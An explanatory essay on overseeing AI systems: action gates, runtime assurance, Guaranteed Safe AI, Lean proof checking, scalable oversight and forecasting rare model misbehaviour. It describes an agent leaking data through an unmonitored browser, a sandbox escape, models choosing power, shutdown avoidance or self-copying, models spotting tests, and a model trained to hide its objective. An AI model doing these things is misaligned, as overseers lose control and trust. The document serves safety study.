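McCann (2026), in *The Two Boundaries*, starts from Rice's theorem and concludes that overseers should govern a system's effects, such as database writes, instead of trying to decide how its programs will behave. In McCann's design, code may compute anything but cannot act directly. To send an email, it produces a structured request that states the action and its details, and a gate either carries out the request or refuses. The gate checks whether the request has the right permission, which is easy to decide because the request is a short piece of data. It doesn't have to predict what the program will do next. Operating systems work in a similar way when a program asks to open a file.

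McCann illustrates the problem with an agent whose outgoing emails pass through a filter but whose web browser does not. The agent looks up sensitive data, encodes it in a web address and opens the page, which sends the data out. Small gaps matter over a long task. If monitoring covers 99% of the routes an agent can act through, the chance that at least one of 100 actions goes unmonitored is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This calculation treats the actions as independent, but an agent that has found a gap might use it repeatedly.

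A gate on every route limits the agent's actions whatever its objective is. It also enforces whatever policy people give it, including a bad one, as McCann says. The browser example suggests that good policies will be hard to write. An agent allowed to browse would be allowed to open that page, so the gate could stop the leak only by detecting disguised data in the web address. McCann's design was meant to avoid such questions about meaning. Most existing agent software would need rebuilding, because it mixes computing with acting. The gate must also be the only way out, which is hard to ensure, as an escape from OpenAI's test environment showed in July 2026.

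### A fallback that takes over

A gate that blocks an email leaves everything as it was, but blocking a command to a fast-moving car is less useful because the car keeps moving. Runtime assurance addresses this by pairing a complicated, unverified controller with a simple one that engineers have verified. A monitor watches the system and switches to the simple controller early enough for it to keep the system safe.

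Suppose an unverified planner is driving a car at 20 m/s (about 45 mph) towards a fixed obstacle. The fallback does nothing except brake. It takes 0.5 seconds to act, and then slows the car by 5 m/s every second. The distance it needs is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 10 + 40 = 50 m

where the 10 m is what the car covers during the delay and the 40 m is the braking distance. The monitor therefore hands over when the gap has shrunk to 50 m. The planner might have been about to brake, swerve or speed up, but the monitor has no need to know which.

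Engineers would add a margin. A monitor that measures the gap every tenth of a second could react 2 m late, so it should act at 52 m. The calculation also assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay. If the planner could accelerate at 2 m/s² for that half second, the car would reach 21 m/s and need about 54 m to stop. A related technique, called shielding, checks each action that a learned system proposes and replaces only those that could lead to a violation. A shield in this car might leave the steering alone and override the accelerator.

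Both techniques depend on having a safe state to go to. A stationary car is usually safe, though not always on a motorway. The equivalent is less obvious for an agent halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new database, because stopping might leave the records unusable.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed giving AI systems in general the kind of guarantee that the braking calculation gives the car. Their approach has three components:

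- **World model:** a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. For the car, this covers its speed, its brakes, the delay and the position of the obstacle.
- **Safety specification:** a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The car must not hit the obstacle.
- **Verifier:** a method that produces a proof, or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that people can check. For the car, this is the calculation that 50 m is enough.

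Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone cannot give this level of assurance for the most dangerous systems. They note that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT in detail over several months, yet users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release.

The usual objection is that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. The proof is valid, but it assumes a dry road. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car by only 2.5 m/s every second, the car needs 10 + 80 = 90 m to stop, but the monitor still triggers the brakes only when the gap is 50 m. After the delay the car has 40 m left to brake, and it hits the obstacle at √(20² − 2 × 2.5 × 40), or about 14 m/s.

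Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a guarantee proved for n steps should hold with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1%, this lower bound is 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. An agent can easily take more than 1,000 steps, and somebody still has to justify the value of ε. They also propose monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold and switch to a backup if they don't. For example, a car that detected rain could start braking at 90 m.

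They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably enough to endanger humanity would show that accurate world models are possible. But the AI might hold such a model in a form that people cannot inspect, so its existence wouldn't show that people could build one to verify the AI. Their most convincing reply is that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, a regulator can challenge a stated braking rate more easily than an assumption implicit in a set of test results.

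Critics of formal verification doubt that anyone can describe the world completely enough for it to work. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack anything close to complete sets of rules, and that even with such rules, it would be very hard to collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that some proposals would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A commenter on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* pointed out that a world model for an AI that writes software would have to distinguish safe code from code with undiscovered security flaws, which probably takes nearly as much intelligence as the AI itself has. This is again the problem of a weaker mind predicting a stronger one.

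People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest describing a set of things a person might do and requiring the system to be safe for all of them. This avoids having to predict human behaviour, but it can greatly limit what the system can do. If a pedestrian might step out 5 m ahead at any moment and stand still, the car in the example can never go faster than 5 m/s (11 mph), the highest speed from which it can stop in 5 m.

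### The state of the work in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded work on these ideas since 2024 through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple initially directed. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had cancelled its plan to fund a team developing specialised AI for the programme because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities.

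Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, set out its new direction in May 2026. She reports in *Safeguarded AI* that £18 million has moved from specialised AI to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. International agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Its applications may still include a main controller, monitor and backup that engineers certify together, as in the car.

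Cybersecurity is probably a sensible place to start, because much of what the model has to describe is other software. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier American military research programme in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect connections between power grids, water systems and other infrastructure.

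Progress on world models for less orderly settings is harder to find. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes them in its research agenda but describes them as still challenging to construct. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn models that can be formally analysed. It cites early results for parts of the idea but presents the whole as a vision.

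Ammann expects AI agents to do most of the work of writing proofs, with a small trusted program checking each one, as already happens with some AI-written mathematics. People would not have to trust the agents, but they would still have to examine the specifications and the assumptions about the world, because a proof checker will accept a valid proof that assumes a dry road even when the road is wet.

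## AI-written mathematics that is checked instead of foreseen

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts, written by a model it had not released, with solutions to or progress on 372 open problems. Less than 24 hours later it withdrew three of them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error (for example, a plus in place of a minus). The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

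Nobody could have predicted which problems the model would solve, let alone how. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), and it made headway on roughly 9% of them. A forecast based on the 45% rate in an earlier OpenAI announcement would have been about 1,400 problems too high. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* put the computing used for an average result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. With computing needs that low, a company can tolerate thousands of failures, provided somebody can tell them from the successes.

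About 45% of the papers came with computer code meant to help with this, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the proof-checking language Lean. The three withdrawn papers had no such code. Fortnow (2026), in *OpenAI Math Collection*, quotes a warning from OpenAI's notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Unformalized results are those that haven't been written in a language precise enough for a computer to check.

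### Finding and checking

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Suppose someone asks for two whole numbers, both greater than 1, whose product is 8,051. A person who tries the prime numbers in order fails 22 times before reaching 83, which goes into 8,051 exactly 97 times. Anyone given the answer can confirm it with one multiplication, 83 × 97.

A quick solver might factor 8,051 by noticing that it is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). The person checking the answer doesn't need to know this trick and can just multiply 83 by 97. The same multiplication would confirm a lucky guess, or an answer from a program whose methods nobody understands.

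Some answers are much harder to check. A depot manager can tick off the ten addresses on the delivery planner's route, but confirming that no other route is shorter may take as much work as finding the route did. Long proofs are also hard to check. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes Harald Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. Helfgott announced the proof in 2013 and later repaired it, and it grew to more than 500 pages. A computer verified it in November 2026.

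### How a proof checker works

Lean breaks a long proof into steps that are each about as easy to check as a multiplication. Take the theorem that the sum of two even numbers is even:

1. A person or an AI writes the statement in Lean's language: for all whole numbers *m* and *n*, if *m* is even and *n* is even, then *m* + *n* is even. "Even" has a formal definition, namely twice some whole number.
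2. The writer supplies a proof. By the definition, *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b* for some whole numbers *a* and *b*. So *m* + *n* = 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*), which is twice a whole number.
3. Lean expands this into a complete record of the argument, called a proof term, which leaves nothing for a reader to fill in.
4. A small program called the kernel goes through the record and accepts each step only if Lean's fixed rules allow it.

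If the writer had put 2(*a* − *b*) in the last line, the kernel would have rejected the proof. It would also reject a sign error on page 150 of a paper.

In *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn explains that people who rely on a proof need to trust only the kernel that checks it, not whoever wrote it. A correct kernel will reject a false step even if the software that prepares the proof record is faulty or the AI that wrote the proof was badly trained. Rice's theorem is no obstacle, because the kernel only has to confirm that a finished proof follows the rules, not discover whether a statement is true.

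Nobody has to follow the argument either. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The agents took 11 days and wrote about 13 million lines of Lean. A person reading one line a second, without sleeping, would need about 150 days to read them all.

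### Mistakes in the kernel

In July 2026 Lean's kernel accepted a false proof. Ramana Kumar had used AI to produce an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about what happens when someone repeats a simple calculation. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), reports in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition, and that the proof relied on this gap. The proof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker, which had an unrelated bug. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the bug report.

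Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, doubted that independent checkers were worth the trouble. He knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed, and he compared the stored proofs they need to a spare car towed behind the first. Two days later, de Moura reported that an OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity had found further mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them. This suggests that a second checker helps, but an optimiser that searches for a false proof both will accept may still find one.

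*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that by October Lean came with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it will never accept a contradiction, provided standard set theory is consistent. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. The official kernel checked the proof, which makes the reassurance slightly circular. Faults in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could still matter. Its developers therefore made a second version in another programming language, since the same fault is unlikely to occur in both.

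When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November, mathematicians turned to con-leche to check it, as con-leche's developer, Breitner (2026), recounts in *Riemann con leche*. Breitner had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. That is encouraging, although training that rewards accepted proofs would also reward a successful exploit.

### Whether the statement is the right one

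Even a perfect kernel could not check whether a formal statement matches what people wanted to prove. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance but is false, because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

People would soon notice that mistake, because Lean would reject any proof of the false statement. The more dangerous mistakes make a statement too easy to prove. If somebody required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the statement would apply to no numbers, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it. Someone who saw only that the proof had passed might believe that it established Fermat's Last Theorem.

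How much someone must read to check a formal statement depends on the theorem. One of the October papers shows that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how the prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region that earlier methods could not rule out. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement takes nine lines and uses a definition already in Lean's main library. By contrast, the formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom Math proved in Lean in November, depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, because the theorem lists every finite simple group, and a wrong definition would probably leave one off the list and make the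 theorem false.

The code may also prove less than the paper claims. Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena found about 38 whose code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to settle Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered more, but readers could easily have assumed it did. Without those 38, about 250 results remain, roughly a third of the number of papers. This is close to the share of results that Quanta Magazine says have formal proofs.

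Smaller projects make similar mistakes. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a check of 26 Lean files behind claims on the same website. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved.

A person can guard against an AI proving the wrong statement by writing the statement before the AI starts work. Lean's manual describes a tool called comparator, which takes a trusted statement and an untrusted proof. It builds the proof in an isolated computing environment, has Lean's kernel check it, and confirms that the proved statement matches the trusted one. People also need to check which axioms the proof uses, because it may rely on an unproved assumption added as an axiom or on "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

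Even a correct formal proof may not match the written one. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) argue in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that an AI translating a paper into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's formal proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written proof. This matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the formal theorem is true, but a good deal to a mathematician who plans to reuse the written argument and may be relying on a step that no computer has checked.

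### Judging research proposals

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Suppose a research funder wants to know whether an AI model can recognise good ideas. The funder asks both experts and the model to pick the better proposal in each of 100 pairs. The model agrees with the experts on 60.

If a model matched the experts' choices in 60 of 100 pairs of proposals, this would be weak evidence of good judgement, because tossing a coin for each pair would usually match between 40 and 60. With 1,000 pairs, coin tosses would usually match between 47% and 53%, so a score of 60% would be much more convincing, but the experts would have to read 2,000 proposals.

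The experts' choices are also a weaker standard than a proof. Nobody can check by calculation which proposal is better, and a second group of experts might choose differently. The funder might eventually learn whether the chosen project succeeded, but not what the rejected one would have achieved.

### Helping a weaker judge

Scalable oversight is the attempt to let people, or weaker AI systems, supervise work they could not judge by themselves. One method is critique, in which an AI model lists possible faults in the work and a person decides whether each is real. For example, a reader who could not have found a sign error in a long paper might be able to confirm it once a model pointed to the line.

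*AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. If one defends a long mathematical paper and the other objects to a line on page 150, the judge can rule on that line without reading the rest. The hope is that an honest debater can always lead the judge to a point small enough to check, and that lying is harder than exposing a lie. Debate works less well when the dispute cannot be narrowed to such a point, as with two proposals whose merits depend on dozens of uncertain guesses.

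Experiments give some support to debate. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked judges questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Human judges chose the correct answer from two options 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after a debate. But the debaters could quote from the story, and software marked whether each quotation was genuine. The judges therefore had a limited way to check the debaters' claims, which a judge of research proposals would not have.

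*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how well oversight works as the gap in ability between the overseer and the system it oversees grows. The researchers had language models of different strengths play four games between an overseer and a system trying to get past it. They gave each model a chess-style Elo rating for each game and compared it with the model's rating for general ability. They modelled skill at a game as flat while a player is too weak to play properly, then rising with general ability, then flat again once the player is as good as the game allows.

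They also studied a chain, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Suppose a task favours the overseer by 400 Elo points, but the system is 800 points stronger. If the overseer checks the system directly, it is 400 points behind and succeeds about 9% of the time. With one model in between, there are two even contests, and the chance of winning both is 0.5², or 25%. With three in between, each overseer has about a 76% chance of winning its contest, and the chance of winning all four is 0.76⁴, or about 33%. With seven in between, the chance of winning each contest rises to about 85%, but a failure in any of the eight breaks the chain, so the overall chance falls to 0.85⁸, or about 27%.

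For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimated these success rates:

| Game | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about hidden identities | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor hidden in code | 10.0% |
| War game | 9.4% |

The rates fall further as the gap widens. Games are a rough stand-in for overseeing real work, so the exact percentages probably mean little outside them. But even the best rate is only about 50%, far less reliable than a proof checker's kernel. Bengio and colleagues report that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI inside their companies, including for safety evaluations, and warn that people may struggle to verify the oversight system itself.

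### Consequences that appear only after use

For theorems, checking an optimiser's output, for example with Lean, almost removes the need to predict its behaviour. The optimiser can search in any way, as long as people check the results and use only those that pass. This works because a manuscript has no effect until somebody relies on it, the check can take as long as it needs, and a proof that is valid today will still be valid next year. OpenAI could withdraw three papers without having to repair much else.

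Even with theorems, though, checking can carry risks. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its Fermat code, the author put all 13 million lines in a sandbox before trying to run them, because AI-written code could in theory delete files. A correct answer can also do harm. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on how hard it is to find the two primes that multiply to make a very large number. If 8,051 were somebody's key, multiplying 83 by 97 would confirm that they were the right primes, but it would not show that publishing them would expose that person's messages.

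For most other products, a check before use covers only part of what matters. Chemists can confirm that a new drug has the intended structure, but a rare side effect may appear only after thousands of people have taken it. Benefits can be just as slow to appear. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for the October results, but expected some to follow if mathematicians came to understand the ideas behind them.

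To check an optimiser's output, people have to predict how that output will behave, but not how the optimiser searches. An engineer who receives a bridge design from an AI has to calculate how the bridge will behave in a high wind, as they would for a human colleague's design. Predicting the bridge's behaviour is usually easier than predicting the AI's, because the design stays the same while the engineer examines it and nobody drives across the bridge until the engineer approves the design.

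An agent's commands and a chatbot's replies often take effect at once. A command can delete a database as soon as it runs, and bad medical advice may reach a patient as soon as the model writes it. Developers cannot have a person check every reply to millions of users before it is sent, so they need some estimate of how often a model will go wrong to decide whether to release it.

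## Forecasts of how often a language model will misbehave

According to *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), developers typically test a language model on hundreds to thousands of prompts, while released models answer billions a day. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 responses has about a 97% chance of not appearing in a test of 3,000 prompts, but would occur about 10,000 times in a billion responses.

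### What a clean test shows

Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three to work out how high a failure rate could be after a test with no failures. Suppose that each response has the same unknown probability p of being bad, and that one bad response makes the next no more or less likely to be bad. The probability of getting no bad responses in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

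(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a model has no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%, which is compatible with 1,000 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the test cannot show whether it is. The developer would need 3 million responses without a failure to lower the limit to one in a million, and even that rate would allow 1,000 failures in a billion uses. The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, with miles in place of prompts.

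The trials have to be independent. If the 3,000 prompts are 30 questions, each reworded 100 times, and the model responds to the rewordings alike, the developer has only 30 trials and the limit is about 10%. The prompts can differ in risk, though. If the developer draws them at random from the prompts users will send, p is the average rate.

Such a sample is hard to get before release because test prompts may not resemble later use. People may find new uses for a model, and attackers adapt when their first attempts fail, as KataGo's attackers did. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test. *Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) found that recent models are getting better at telling tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities.

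### Forecasting from small probabilities

A test that records only "bad" or "not bad" throws away useful information. Because language models choose their text partly at random, a prompt that produced a refusal might produce a dangerous answer on the next try, or on one try in 10,000. Jones and colleagues call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They use the riskiest prompts in a small test to forecast how risky the worst prompts will be in a much larger release:

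1. Draw a sample of test prompts from the same source as the prompts the model will meet after release.
2. Estimate p, the probability of a bad response, for each prompt. One way is to generate many responses and count the bad ones. If "bad" means one exact sentence, researchers can instead calculate p from the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive piece of text.
3. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). The score rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities.
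4. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the fraction of test prompts that scored at least as high.
5. Fit a straight line between the scores and the logarithms of those fractions. If one prompt in n reaches the score ψ, the line is log(1/n) = aψ + b, where a is negative because high scores are rare.
6. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release. Rearranging gives ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a, and converting back gives p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))). This is the forecast for the worst of n prompts.

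On such a line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p by the same factor. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁸, and the worst has a p of 10⁻⁴. Then −log₁₀ p has halved, from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a p of 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 a p of 10⁻¹. The developer should then expect one of those 100,000 prompts to work one time in ten, although the most effective prompt in the test would work only once in 10,000 tries.

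The reason to expect a straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of rare floods from a few decades of records. The largest values in big samples tend to follow one of three distributions, whatever the rest of the data looks like. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this plot. Their argument for this choice is an analogy to how models improve during training, which is suggestive but not a proof. When they plotted the values, many of the tails were roughly straight, but some were not.

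The worst prompt is not the only thing a developer might want to forecast. If n users each send one prompt and get one response, the probability of at least one bad response is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

If each of a million prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad response, the chance of at least one bad response is about 63%. An attacker who sent them all would probably succeed, even though no single prompt looks dangerous.

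### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on models made by Anthropic, where most of the researchers worked. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, they had another model write 100,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful information. They made forecasts from as few as 100 of these prompts and compared the forecasts with the models' behaviour on tens of thousands of others.

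They also looked for misaligned choices, meaning choices that go against what the developer intended. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a business gives a model before customers use it, and asked the same model multiple-choice questions under each one. Some answers would give the model more power, keep it from being shut down, or copy its data elsewhere.

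The table gives the average factor by which forecasts were off. A forecast of 1 in 1,000 when the truth is 1 in 10,000 is off by a factor of 10. The simpler method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

| Quantity forecast | Gumbel method | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous topics: probability for the worst prompt | 47 | 235 |
| Dangerous topics: share of prompts above a set risk | 6 | 4,500 |
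| Dangerous topics: chance of at least one bad response | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the worst system prompt, where none in the test exceeded 50% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 11 | 13,000 |

The misses averaged 47 but varied widely. About 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, so some of the others must have been very far out. The direction of the misses also matters, because a forecast that is too low could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The Gumbel method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

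Most of these results concern the probability of one exact sentence or keyword, but a model can give the same dangerous instructions in many different words. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers generated at least 100 responses to each prompt and counted those that contained a key term. The forecasts of the worst prompt's probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and they were correct 75% of the time about whether it would exceed 50%. But testing 10,000 prompts this way requires at least a million responses, and it would take far longer with an agent that needs hours for each attempt.

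Jones and colleagues tested their forecasts only against simulated releases. Their largest extrapolations covered roughly a thousandfold increase in prompts, whereas going from 1,000 test prompts to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They expect forecasts for billions of prompts to need "only slightly more extrapolation". This seems optimistic, because their errors tended to grow with the size of the release and they fitted the line to only ten points. They leave estimating the uncertainty of each forecast to later work, but a developer would want that estimate before relying on a forecast of one in a million.

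They also did not test what happens when later prompts differ from the test prompts. One remedy they propose is to keep forecasting after release, using the prompts that people actually send. The highest p seen so far would then give some warning before the first bad response. Another approach is to search for prompts that make the model misbehave. A search can find failures that a random sample would miss, but it may turn up prompts that no user would send, and finding a failure does not show how often it will occur.

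### Predictable averages and surprising abilities

A forecast of this kind covers one model, but developers would also like to know what their next model will do. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) explains that a model's average performance at predicting text improves smoothly and predictably as developers scale up its training, but its particular abilities and outputs are hard to foresee. The paper argues that the predictable improvement encourages companies to build larger models, while the unpredictable abilities and outputs make the consequences of releasing those models hard to anticipate.

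Pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the piece of text that actually came next, averaged over a large body of text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and one tenth gives 2.3. The average has tended to follow a scaling law in which it is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number of adjustable connections in the model. If α were 0.1, a model ten times larger would have a loss about 21% lower.

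A model's average loss can hide a large change in one ability. Suppose one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum. A model that gives the right answers a probability of one tenth has a loss of 2.3 on those words, and a model that always gets them right with certainty has a loss of zero. Learning arithmetic perfectly would therefore lower the average by only 0.00023, too little to notice on the overall curve. The average can also hide a change in how likely a model is to give a rare dangerous response.

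Even the average loss can depart from its past trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed the losses OpenAI had published for 13 of its models on the same sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend from February to November would have expected a fall of about 0.017, but the new rate gives about 0.117.

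The rate may have been fast because OpenAI was catching up. In *gw's Shortform*, posted on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argued that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the fast rate may not last, but knowing this in advance would have required information about the company's research that the curve did not contain.

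Loss also doesn't reflect the later stages of training, which shape much of how a model behaves. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool for forecasting how strong a model will be after pre-training, but notes that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of general capability. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed loss still rises about half as fast as it does among the best such models.

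Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's loss began to fall faster, two broad indexes of capability did not rise any faster. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a longer output.

The choice of measure matters for oversight because Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using loss, or equivalently perplexity, to inform shared safety standards. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would agree on limits based partly on loss, and would not cross one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit might slow development, but it could also push companies towards reinforcement learning, whose effects on behaviour loss would not measure. Because loss is an average, a model within the limit could still have a rare and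 dangerous failure.

### Whether errors are consistent

Two models that fail equally often can fail in very different ways. For example, if a bridge is 100 metres long, one model might estimate 108 and 112 metres equally often, and another 90 and 110 equally often. Both are wrong every time, but the first always overestimates, while the second's estimates are right on average.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separate these kinds of error with a standard formula:

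error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the truth, and variance is how widely the answers scatter around their average. The first model has a bias of 10 and a variance of 4, so its error is 10² + 4 = 104, and variance makes up about 4% of it. The second has no bias and a variance of 100, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". Error-incoherence would be low for a model that competently pursued the wrong goal, like the agent in the maze that always went to red objects.

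The researchers generally ran models at least 30 times on each task, including science questions, programming problems and questions about safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more of its error came from variance. Harder questions usually take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less consistent with one another, although about as accurate as the shorter ones. Difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but this does not show that length causes the inconsistency, because a model may write more after it has lost track of the problem.

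The effect of model size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and somewhat less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained networks to imitate an optimiser moving step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the correct target sooner than they learned to move towards it consistently.

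A model can improve even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. If bias² falls from 8 to 1 and variance from 2 to 1, the total error falls from 10 to 2, while variance's share of it rises from 20% to 50%.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence supports this for tasks with clear right answers, where they believed the training objective was close to the intended one. They worry that if developers reward the wrong thing, consistent error would come to make up most of the total error as models improve, so the study gives little reassurance about a model that has learned a bad objective well.

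Consistent and inconsistent errors call for different tests and remedies. A consistent failure appears the first time a developer tries the right prompt, but an inconsistent one may appear only after many tries. Averaging several answers reduces inconsistency, since the mean of four independent answers has a quarter of the variance of one, but it leaves the bias unchanged. It also cannot undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting a file. Consistent failures can violate the rule of three's assumption of independent trials, because everyone who puts the model in the same situation may get the same bad response.

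### Making failures easier to anticipate

Developers usually try to make failures rarer, but they could also try to make them easier to anticipate. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposes treating predictability as a field of research related to safety and explainability but separate from both. It suggests using machine learning on the growing stock of test results and human feedback to predict where an AI system will perform well. The hope is that users will then know when to rely on the system.

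Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems for transcribing 1,000 scanned pages, 100 of which are handwritten. The first makes 20 errors scattered at random. The second makes 50 errors, but 48 of them are on the handwritten pages. If staff transcribe the handwritten pages themselves, the second system leaves only two errors. Transcribing 100 pages by hand would remove only about two of the first system's errors, leaving about 18. The second system is the better choice, despite being less accurate, because the hospital knows where most of its errors will be.

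A predictor trained on past results depends on new cases resembling old ones. If the supplier updated the system and it began making most of its errors on typed pages, the staff would keep transcribing the handwritten pages and miss most of them until somebody tested the new version.

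## Audits of a language model trained with a hidden objective

A developer who knew what a model was trying to achieve could anticipate some failures that no test had yet produced. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) examined whether investigators can discover a model's objective. They gave a language model an objective and trained it not to reveal that objective when questioned. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective or how the training had worked.

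### Planting the objective

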